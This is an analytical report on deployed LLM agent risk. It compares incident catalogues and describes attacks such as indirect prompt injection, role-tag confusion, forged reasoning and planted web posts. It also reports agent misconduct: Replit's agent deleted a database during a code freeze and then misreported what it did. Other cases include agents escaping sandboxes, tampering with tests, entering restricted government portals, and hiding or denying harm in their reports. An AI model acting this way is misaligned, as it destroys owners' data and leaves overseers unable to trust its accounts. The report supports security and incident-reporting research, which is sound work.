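# Benign-seeming requests and sophisticated attacks: which puts deployed LLM agents at greater risk

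## What separates a benign-seeming request from a sophisticated attack on an agent?

A large language model (LLM) predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent failures offline to test what caused them. The agents they cover include coding agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms, and wallet agents that sign cryptocurrency transfers.

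Deployed LLM agents fail in very different ways. One wipes a company's records while fixing a bug for an honest user. Another gives its owner's mail to a stranger who asked for it. A third leaks files because an attacker exploited several software flaws together. Whether ordinary-looking requests or skilled attacks put agents at greater risk depends largely on which of these failures count as the result of ordinary-looking requests.

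### What tools and authority add to a chatbot

A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent carries out the action itself, and some actions cannot be undone. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted shell access in a live laboratory, and twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to break them.

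An agent's authority matters as much as its tools. In the conference talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) of Nvidia's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) define an agent partly by delegated authorization, meaning that it acts as the user. When an agent sends an email, the mail server receives valid credentials, and nothing in the request shows whether the user wanted to send it. Lynch and Harang also grade designs by how freely the model can chain its calls. In a fixed chain, developers know the whole data flow in advance. Once the program can loop, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, so checking them all beforehand is unrealistic.

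Delegation raises the question of whose wishes count. Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, controls the environment it runs in and can change or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone else who can reach the agent, which may include anyone who has its email address. A display name in a chat channel doesn't prove ownership, since people can often choose their own.

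### Why instructions and data arrive together

The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens: the developer's instructions, the owner's request, the web page a tool has just fetched, and the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the usual way of marking boundaries in this sequence, which is to wrap each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model should treat text with a tool tag as information and never follow instructions in it.

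Ye and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations reflect the tags around a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the activations, so the classifiers could learn only from the tag's effect. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The passages of model reasoning scored an average 85% probability of being reasoning with correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. They still scored 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags, which should have marked every word as outside input. In this test, the style of the text had more effect than its tag. Other models showed the same pattern when text that read like a user's message was inside tool tags.

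In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most.

David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can fix that completely, because a database engine distinguishes commands from data and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can cause to misuse its privileges. The post argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The classifier results fit that view for the models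 that Ye and colleagues examined, though they can't rule out a future training method that makes the tags effective.

### Prompt injection and untrusted components

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page, document, email or support ticket. One of David C's examples is a job applicant who, without needing access to the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

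An untrusted component is a tool, skill, package or server that is malicious, or that somebody changed after the user approved it. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a particular job. Agents often encounter untrusted components because many load tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for calling tools that other parties publish. Wang and colleagues label the cause an untrusted instruction if the agent obeyed text from an untrusted channel, and an untrusted component if the tool itself was hostile or altered.

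### Two scales, three classes

People often confuse whether anyone involved in a failure wanted the harm with how much skill it took to cause it.

Intent is the easier of the two to record. Wang and colleagues label the adversary in each incident as nobody, the author of some content, the supplier of a component, someone in conversation with the agent, or the owner. They sensibly leave malicious owners out of their replications, since an agent that does what a malicious owner wants has not failed its owner. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, likewise has a separate category for safety failures that no adversary triggered. Wang and colleagues' label also seems fairly dependable. When they had a second model re-label 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 of them on whether an attacker was present.

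The attacker's skill is harder to judge, and it is not among the six properties their catalogue labels for each incident. Attacks that need little skill are easy enough to identify. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted Reddit posts that sent web agents to a hostile site, which required no understanding of machine learning. They tried elaborate posts with images and a purpose-made discussion group, but the barest posts, which just told the agent to visit the site, worked best. The success rates are old, since the agents date from early 2025, but the point about skill doesn't depend on them.

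A sophisticated attacker may run an optimiser that searches for the characters most likely to change the model's output, or spend a long time tailoring inputs to one target. Li and colleagues note that many optimisation methods need access to the model's internals or a very large number of queries, which someone attacking a closed commercial product often lacks. An attacker may also chain software flaws together, which draws on conventional security work. Lynch and Harang say that most AI vulnerabilities have no impact until they are chained to ordinary ones.

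Some attacks fall between these two categories. Ye and colleagues built an attack that forges a passage of the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treats an outsider's argument as its own conclusion. The forgery consists of ordinary words, and an auxiliary model writes it in a single attempt. But when they rephrased the forgeries to remove the target's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%, so the attack depended mostly on knowing that style. Once someone has discovered this, other attackers need only the script. It therefore makes sense to measure skill by what an attacker has to supply at the time of the attack. By that measure, an attack can become less sophisticated once someone packages it for reuse.

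Harm that nobody wants has no attacker whose skill one could measure, so the two scales give three classes:

- A **no-attacker failure** is harm an agent causes while nobody involved is trying to bring it about.
- A **plain-language attack** is a hostile request or planted text that uses ordinary words and needs no technical skill.
- A **sophisticated attack** needs optimised inputs, chained software flaws or a long search tailored to the target.

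Four short cases show how the sorting works.

| Event | Who wants the harm? | Skill needed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a live database during a bug fix | Nobody | None | No-attacker failure |
| A stranger asks an agent for its owner's emails | The stranger | Ordinary words | Plain-language attack (direct) |
| A web page carries text instructing visiting agents to send private data | The page's author | Ordinary words | Plain-language attack (indirect) |
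| An email exploits several product flaws in a chain | The sender | Finding and linking the flaws | Sophisticated attack (indirect) |

All but the third have a well-known counterpart: the July 2025 deletion of SaaStr's production database by a coding agent from the software company Replit, the non-owner requests that Shapira and colleagues describe, and EchoLeak, an exploit that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

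The wording of a request does not determine whether it is an attack, since a colleague with a legitimate reason and a thief with a false story might send an agent the same sentence. An agent can also cause harm by following text from a third party who meant none. Wang and colleagues reran the decisive step of 208 harmful sessions, changing one element at a time. In 21 of those sessions, removing text from a third party who was not an attacker at least halved the rate of harm. The mechanism is much like that of indirect injection, but these sessions are still classed as having no attacker.

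"Benign-seeming" describes how a request looks, and it covers both no-attacker failures and plain-language attacks. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about which risk is greater. In an invented example, a company loses 40 units a year to no-attacker failures, 35 to plain-language attacks and 25 to sophisticated ones. Someone who divides the losses by intent finds that attackers cause 60% of them and concludes that security is the main problem. If they are divided by skill instead, 75% needed no technical skill, which suggests that sophisticated attacks are a minor problem.

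Untrusted components fit this scheme badly. The supplier is hostile, so the harm is an attack. But the person talking to the agent is usually an honest owner who has asked it to install something useful, and to the agent the job looks like any other installation. Suppliers' skill also varies widely, from writing a misleading tool description in plain English to breaking into a trusted publisher's release process. Sometimes the agent's judgement hardly matters. In two of the replications by Wang and colleagues, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm, and they concede that these cases measure the component more than the model. Kumar and colleagues also put malicious components in a separate category. It is safer to count them separately from the three classes, because including them in any one class could change which class ranks highest.

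### A yardstick for comparing the classes

To say that one class puts agents at greater risk than another, one needs a common quantity. The natural candidate is expected loss:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times p \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of times a year the situation arises, $p$ is the chance that the agent fails each time, and $s$ is the average loss per failure. The situation is a task that exposes the agent to a hazard in the case of no-attacker failures, and an attempt that reaches the agent in the case of attacks.

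Again with invented figures, a coding agent with access to live data might do 2,000 ordinary tasks a year. If it fails on 1% of them at an average cost of \$5,000 per failure, the expected loss is \$100,000 a year. If it also faces two skilled attacks a year, half of which succeed at \$40,000 each, the expected loss from attacks is \$40,000. The agent fails fifty times as often per attack as per ordinary task, but attacks cause less than half the expected loss. If a successful attack costs \$200,000 instead, attacks cause the larger loss, so the comparison depends on frequency, failure rate and cost per failure together.

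Incident catalogues don't measure this quantity. The number of incidents on record for a class is roughly $N \times p \times r$, where $r$ is the chance that a failure becomes public and someone adds it to the catalogue. We can't recover $N$ or $p$ without knowing $r$, and there is little reason to think $r$ is the same for every class. A deleted database is hard to miss, while the victim of a quiet data theft may never notice it. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot give failure rates because their records don't include a count of the deployments or agent runs from which the failures came. Counting incidents also ignores the size of the loss, since a malware campaign with many victims gets one record. A demonstration such as EchoLeak, where no customer suffered documented harm, provides no evidence about $N$ because a researcher created the situation on purpose.

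Red-team studies have the opposite gap. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. This estimates only $p$, and only for a particular situation. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave up credit card details in all 10 trials once it had landed on a planted Reddit post, but the attack failed in all 10 trials when the researchers gave the agent the link to the malicious site directly. They kept their posts off busy pages to avoid harming real users, so it is unknown how often working agents would have come across one. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate a rate, because one concrete case was enough to show that a vulnerability exists.

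Even if an attack works on only 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

For attacks, $N$ and $p$ are not independent. Attackers repeat and share what works, so a weakness that few people exploit this year may draw many attempts next year. There is no similar reason for the number of test suites connected to a live database to rise when agents handle them badly.

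## What do records of real incidents show, and how far can they be trusted?

Two catalogues from 2026 cover LLM agents across many kinds of work, and they differ on how often attackers cause the harm. Wang and colleagues found no attacker behind 62 of the 72 real-world incidents that did harm. Kumar and colleagues, who counted harmful events in which a generative AI system acted, recorded 44 attacks and 34 failures without an attacker. Different definitions explain some of this gap, and different sources probably explain some more. In both catalogues, the attacks that researchers demonstrate are seldom the events that hurt anyone.

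### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

For their ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues used LLM agents to search the web in six rounds for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They counted an event if an action an agent took through a tool either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. They included attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products but excluded failures of research prototypes.

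The search produced 253 incidents. A second set of agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or the name of a model, for a total of 244 verified incidents. Of the other nine, seven remained unconfirmed and two contradicted their sources. One of those two came from a headline that claimed an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Because 30% of the records needed a correction, a tally taken straight from news stories would deserve little trust.

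Of the 244 incidents, the researchers kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They dropped failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and incidents that nobody could reproduce without training a model. Of the 199, 72 did harm in real use, 89 are attacks demonstrated in research, 28 come from vendors' evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns from threat reports.

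Harms in the wild and demonstrated harms rarely had the same cause. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, which occurred in 32 cases, while agents disclosed data in 10. The demonstrated injections disclosed data in 44 cases and changed systems without authorisation in 27.

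The root causes, with the wording of the labelling guide simplified, divide as follows.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 | The 72 in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from a web page, email or other untrusted channel | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval | 27 | 21 |
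| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or broke out of a sandbox (an isolated environment) | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| All others | Mostly used a component that was malicious or that somebody had altered | 30 | 9 |

Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 harms in the wild. "Unchecked authority" is partly a catch-all, because the labellers could use it only when no other cause fitted. Wrong targets are a clearer group but a narrow one. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 cases in the whole catalogue, and therefore for at least 19 of the 23 in the wild. These cases are of little use to a company whose agents only answer customers' emails.

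Some of the 72 incidents did not involve deployed agents. Only 6 of the 27 cases of goal overreach arose outside vendors' evaluation environments, but 10 of the 27 caused real-world harm, so at least four of those ten began as tests that reached someone else's systems. The best-known example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Even if all ten cases are excluded, at least 52 of the remaining 62 incidents involved no attacker.

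Incidents without an attacker grew from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. Risk may not have shifted as quickly as these counts did, because other trends also affect them. Demonstrations make up 88 of the 109 incidents with an attacker, so that count mainly depends on how much researchers publish. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 27 are neither harms in the wild nor demonstrations. Nearly all of these 27 must come from vendors' evaluations, so their number depends on what vendors choose to disclose. Wider use of agents and more press attention would also raise the counts.

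Language models also did most of the labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each labelled the incidents from a summary of the report, and GPT-5.6-luna settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was highest on the type of adversary, at 0.88, and lowest on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm, at 0.65.

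The blind relabelling of the 72 harms in the wild differed from the original labels on whether there was an attacker in only six cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still just 0.68, because most of these incidents had no attacker and two labellers guessing in the same proportions would agree about three times in four. The main result would hold even if all six disagreements were attacks that the original labels had missed, since 56 of the 72 incidents would still have no attacker. One of the researchers also read 30 incidents drawn at random and agreed with the adversary and root cause labels in all 30, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

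### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, threat intelligence, incident databases, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving the registry's 487 records, which run from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Every record must have a source that they fetched and a sentence quoted from it. They point out that a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true.

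The registry classifies realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered, separately from how the event came to light. Under the rules on the public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, an attack that a researcher shows to be possible still counts as a demonstration, even on a live product. The table covers all the records first, then only those in which a generative system acted. The second pair of columns sums the figures that Kumar and colleagues give for each level of autonomy.

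| How the event came to light | All records | Realised harm | Generative system acted | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure, no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The 87 accidents in the left half include many that did not involve LLM agents, because the registry also covers machines that move in the physical world without any generative model. There are 44 such records, 43 of them with realised harm, and the totals imply that all of them are counted as safety failures. Nearly half of that row therefore has nothing to do with LLM agents. The row for attacks shrinks because the AI system did not act in 54 of its 110 records. For example, somebody attacked it, or a person acted on its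 output.

Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 242 come from disclosures and demonstrations, but these account for only 3 of the 81 realised harms. A count of records that ignores outcomes therefore mostly reflects the work of security researchers, often the same ones. A single website, embracethered.com, was the first source of 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Removing the ten largest sources raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 40%, so Kumar and colleagues warn against reading that share as the risk of deploying an agent.

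### Why the two balances differ

Failures without an attacker make up 62 of the 72 harmful events in the wild in ROGUE-AI (86%) and 34 of the 78 in the registry (44%). The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, so the compilers must have counted or found different kinds of incidents.

One difference is that Wang and colleagues leave out malicious owners, while the registry has a category for misuse, so a criminal's own agent can enter it as an attack. The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent systems* lists an event of this type from November 2025. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ignore its safety rules and had used it for cyber espionage. That event belongs in a list of harm done with agents, but it is less relevant to a company deciding how to protect its own deployment.

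This exclusion could account for the whole gap only on extreme assumptions. ROGUE-AI's exclusions removed 45 verified incidents in total. Even if all 45 had been harmful attacks, attacks would have risen from 10 to 55, still fewer than the 62 failures without an attacker. Also counting the ten campaigns from threat reports would bring attacks to 65, slightly more than the failures. The true effect must be much smaller, since the exclusions also cover failures of vendors' own platforms, some of which had no attacker. For the registry to match the balance in ROGUE-AI, about 38 of its 44 harmful attacks would have to be removed.

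The difference in dates matters less. ROGUE-AI ends about eight weeks later, in a period with many reports of agents leaving their sandboxes. At the average pace of 2026, those weeks would account for about 15 of the 62 incidents without an attacker. Removing them leaves 47, still far more than 10. The registry starts earlier, which could add some attacks from before 2025.

How the catalogues count campaigns also has a modest effect. Both merge multiple reports of the same event, but Kumar and colleagues record a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of harm. Wang and colleagues keep their ten campaigns separate from the 72 harms in the wild. Adding all ten to those harms would give 62 without an attacker and 20 with one, or 76% without an attacker.

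Whether the agent acted is a better candidate. ROGUE-AI includes an incident only if the agent's own choice caused the harm, and its labellers agreed least on this point. Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty and marked 113 records as debatable. Excluding those records removes 24 of the 124 harmful events in which they had judged that an agent acted. If all 24 were attacks on generative systems, the registry's count of harmful attacks would fall from 44 to 20, and failures without an attacker would lead with 34. The order of the two classes in the registry may therefore depend on contested labels, although even 34 against 20 is far from 62 against 10.

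The rest of the gap probably comes from how the incidents were searched for. Kumar and colleagues drew on security advisories, threat intelligence and reports on the software supply chain, which all deal mainly with attackers. In ROGUE-AI, the first round of searches went by area of agent use, such as coding or payments, and its sources include a user's complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub and a post on X. Such a search would tend to find more cases of deleted files. A record-by-record comparison could test this, because Wang and colleagues publish their list of incidents and each registry record has a permanent identifier.

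Until somebody makes that comparison, we have one catalogue that supports the claim that most harm from agents involves no attacker and one that conflicts with it. Both support the weaker claim that failures without an attacker make up a large share of the known harm, somewhere between two fifths and nine tenths.

### Lists that cover only one side

Three other collections often appear in arguments about agent risk, but their compilers decided in advance which kind of failure would dominate.

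*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers only ordinary use. It started from 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub against 13 projects, including Claude Code. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 that might describe a safety failure, and human reviewers confirmed 547. They rated 326 of the confirmed failures, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. High meant severe damage that could be repaired with a lot of manual work, and critical meant immediate and irreversible harm.

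The reviewers could assign more than one consequence to each failure. They found degraded systems in 411 cases, lost data in 170 and security breaches in 101. The dataset counts a failure as a security breach even if no attacker was involved. More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software, both of which involve changing a working system.

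The labels look consistent. Two trained annotators agreed closely with the lead author, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 on test sets of 30 and 39 issues. But Al Hasan and Biswas define a safety failure as unintended harm during benign use, so we cannot use their data to compare accidents with attacks. The 547 confirmed failures also do not mean that coding agents fail in 3% of sessions, because people file an issue when something has already gone wrong. The 60% severity figure is also affected by what people choose to report, since few users bother to report a small annoyance.

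*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores them for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and for deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five cases show both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

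These cases had no attacker, but they differ from the typical harm in real use, where an agent misses a hazard while doing what its user asked. METR scores the agents' conduct rather than any resulting loss, so the cases do not measure harm. The way they were collected also limits what they show. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share therefore reflects what it publishes, and is little evidence of whether its models misbehave more than others. METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

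*Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), a report by Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, attributes 35.3% of all documented AI incidents to prompt-based exploits. That figure appears to rest on six of 17 cases that the company picked. The report's web page mentions 16 cases, and no whole number out of 16 gives 35.3%, but the company's launch post mentions 17, and six out of 17 is 35.3%. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere between about 17% and 59%.

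The report's categories also overlap. Adversa AI ranks prompt-based exploits ahead of unsafe outputs and data leakage, but a prompt is a cause and a leak is a consequence, so the same event could belong under both. The company also says that 70.6% of the incidents, or 12 of 17, involve generative AI. Its summary contrasts generative AI with agentic AI but doesn't count the cases that involve agents, and some cases concern chatbots, so the 35.3% is not a figure for LLM agents. The report does give a few examples in which, according to the company, simple prompts led to losses above \$100,000. These suggest that plain-language attacks can be expensive, but they don't show how common such attacks are.

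Totals vary even more than percentages. The online index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, about 14 times as many as the registry and 35 times as many as the eligible pool in ROGUE-AI. The size of a list means almost nothing unless its rule for inclusion is also given.

### What never reaches a catalogue

The unknown $r$ in the yardstick above is the chance that a failure becomes public and enters a catalogue. ROGUE-AI lists 62 harms without an attacker and 10 with one. If accidents were more than about six times as likely as attacks to reach the catalogue, attacks would be more frequent than accidents. For the registry, a much smaller difference in $r$, in either direction, would determine which is more frequent.

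Nobody has measured that ratio. There is some reason to expect attacks to be less visible than accidents, since accidents mostly destroy data and injection mostly discloses it. Victims may also take months to publish. METR (2026) described how, in March of that year, somebody stole a key for its account with a model provider through a dashboard that one of its researchers used to run agents. The researcher had built the dashboard with AI-written code, and its login check had been disabled without any warning. METR's report is dated 31 August, five months after the theft and five days before the registry closed. A firm with customers to reassure might well take longer to publish, or not publish at all.

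Incident records also omit many accidents. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 326 failures of high or critical severity in the issue trackers of just 13 projects, while ROGUE-AI lists 62 harms without an attacker across all settings. The two studies judge harm differently, but the general catalogues very probably miss most serious accidents. Some accidents also go unnoticed for a long time. One developer learned of an agent's needlessly expensive cloud set-up only after six months, from a \$2,400 bill. The common assumption that accidents are visible and attacks are hidden is therefore only partly right, and the size of the bias in the records is unknown.

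Publicity also differs between products. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the ROGUE-AI incidents and OpenAI's in 50, compared with 22 for Google's and 11 for Microsoft's. Wang and colleagues think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each product's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include the companies' own evaluations, and a vendor that publishes its failures looks worse in a catalogue than one that keeps them private. A single event can also attract several reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the older AI Incident Database, or about four per incident. It adds that many attacks on AI systems go unreported or are discovered only after deployment.

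Each registry record also counts equally, however large the incident. One covers a research demonstration in which people downloaded a package more than 30,000 times, and another covers code that ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. Counting this way probably understates attacks more than accidents, because an attacker can reuse the same method on many victims, while an agent that wipes a database usually hurts one owner and that owner's customers. The records can't be used to correct for this, because Kumar and colleagues found too little information on financial losses to analyse them. The average loss per failure is therefore unknown, as is the failure rate.

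Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells products for securing agents, and that a process for corrections independent of the employer was not yet running when they closed the registry. Such a company gains if attacks look common, so it is reassuring that the paper strictly separates demonstrations from harm and criticises attack-only tests for ignoring accidents. Its labels had a weaker check than those in ROGUE-AI. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The models that labelled ROGUE-AI's incidents come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies whose products appear most often. The agreement figures show no sign of favouritism, but labellers from companies with a shared interest could share a bias.

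### What a useful report would record

Most public reports describe the outcome and leave out what led to it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) attribute this to the reliance on public data, which excludes sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and browser history. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held, and the compilers could not determine what access the agent's tools had for any of them. Readers therefore cannot learn from the registry which defences work.

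Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to reproduce incidents. In 11 of the 51 cases that they could not reproduce at first, the report had left out a necessary detail of the product, such as whether it displayed images in the agent's replies. They want reports to include the model and its version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the framework around the model, the earlier conversation and the tool output just before the harmful action. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these details. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm, so a deployer who relies on the agent to report its accidents could miss more than half of them.

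Attacks require further detail. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered advice from 23 experts on reporting incidents in which somebody compromises an agent. Their proposals include:

- every read and write of the agent's memory, because an attacker may plant text there long before it has any effect
- the origin of all outside data that the agent used
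- the identity under which it made each tool call, and who first delegated the task
- the tools it actually used as well as those it could have used
- the independence it really had during the incident, which may differ from what its designers intended.

These details would let an investigator distinguish a hostile tool from a trustworthy one that an agent misused after reading planted text. They would also help determine whether the agent's own decision caused the harm, the question on which the two catalogues differ.

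Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise triggers this duty only if it leads to harm. A flaw like EchoLeak would not have to be reported under Article 73 unless somebody suffered a kind of harm that the Act lists. The Act also requires logs, but they need to be kept for only six months, and it doesn't specify fields for tool calls or memory. An attack that gradually alters an agent's memory could last longer than the logs are kept.

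The same experts suggest learning from European aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Authorities there remove identifying details, and the rules protect people who file reports from punishment. METR goes further for the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review the investigations, with access to the models and their training data.

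More detailed reporting has drawbacks. Full logs contain personal data and trade secrets, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a system just to force its owner to disclose that information in a report. An attacker who knows what the reports contain could also design an attack that leaves no trace in them.

Even excellent incident reports would not give a failure rate, because that also requires a record of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's long-running scheme for voluntary aviation reports cannot estimate how often problems occur. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) comes closer, with logs from 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model reads each full session and extracts the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer said or meant. The method finds an episode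 only if the developer objected or corrected the agent, so it misses damage that nobody noticed during the session. Vendors and large deployers could go further with data they already hold, for instance by counting the sessions in which an agent had permission to alter live data and checking that data afterwards.

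## How do agents cause harm when nobody attacks them?

Most accidents with agents begin with an ordinary request. A harmful action is close to the ones the task requires, the agent has permission to take it, and neither software nor a person stops it. The agent may finish the task it was given and cause the damage along the way.

### Deleted databases, lost mail and a mistaken payment

All of these factors were present when Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's production database in July 2025. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which a team makes no changes to its software, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's task as a bug fix, while *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a deployment task and puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

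The hazard was a database shared by the development work and the live site. The agent held production credentials and, according to Kumar and colleagues, issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model, since nothing in the system blocked the commands. The agent misreported its own actions, so it matters that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

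Claude Code deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The agent ran the "destroy" command of Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers from a written description. The command deletes everything Terraform has on record for a given setup, which in this case included the live site, and the agent's cloud credentials allowed it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but this protects little if the agent can confirm the deletion itself.

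A third deletion happened at the company PocketOS in 2026. Qu and colleagues report that an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, erased the production database during a migration, along with a backup stored on the same volume. They cite an account by Jer Crane, who said the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody was asked to confirm the operation, and it happened too fast for anyone to step in.

In another case, an assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, lost an instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. It had permission to delete mail, and apparently only the lost instruction had kept it from doing so. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, made a transfer by mistake. Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, so any useful check has to happen before the agent signs it.

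Agents can also cause harm by entering restricted systems, even if nothing is lost. An OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, including one for Medicare statistics, and an official investigation began in September 2026. In a reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, agents used a saved browser sign-in to enter the restricted area in nearly every session. The reconstruction can't establish that the real agent got in this way, but it shows that an honest research task and a saved sign-in are enough for an agent to enter a restricted area.

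### Why a routine job goes wrong

When a report gives several causes, Wang and colleagues label the incident by the one closest to the agent's decision. The Replit deletion shows why such a rule is necessary. The agent worked on the wrong database, had too much authority and broke an explicit instruction, and each cause suggests a different fix.

An agent can cause harm by performing a reasonable operation on the **wrong target**. For example, many test suites empty their database tables before each run. This is harmless on a temporary database, but the same command destroys a company's records on a live one. The agent cannot notice the difference unless it checks which database the settings point to.

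An agent can also change more than its task requires. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a restricted account for remote login. The agent turned on password login for the whole machine, which weakened the protection of every other account.

**Unchecked authority** lets an agent skip the approval that a person would need. A junior engineer usually has to ask someone before deleting a production server, but an agent with the same credentials can just run the command. The harmful step may also be small and easy to overlook. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to make sure teammates had no access problems and made its scripts and log files writable by every user on the machine.

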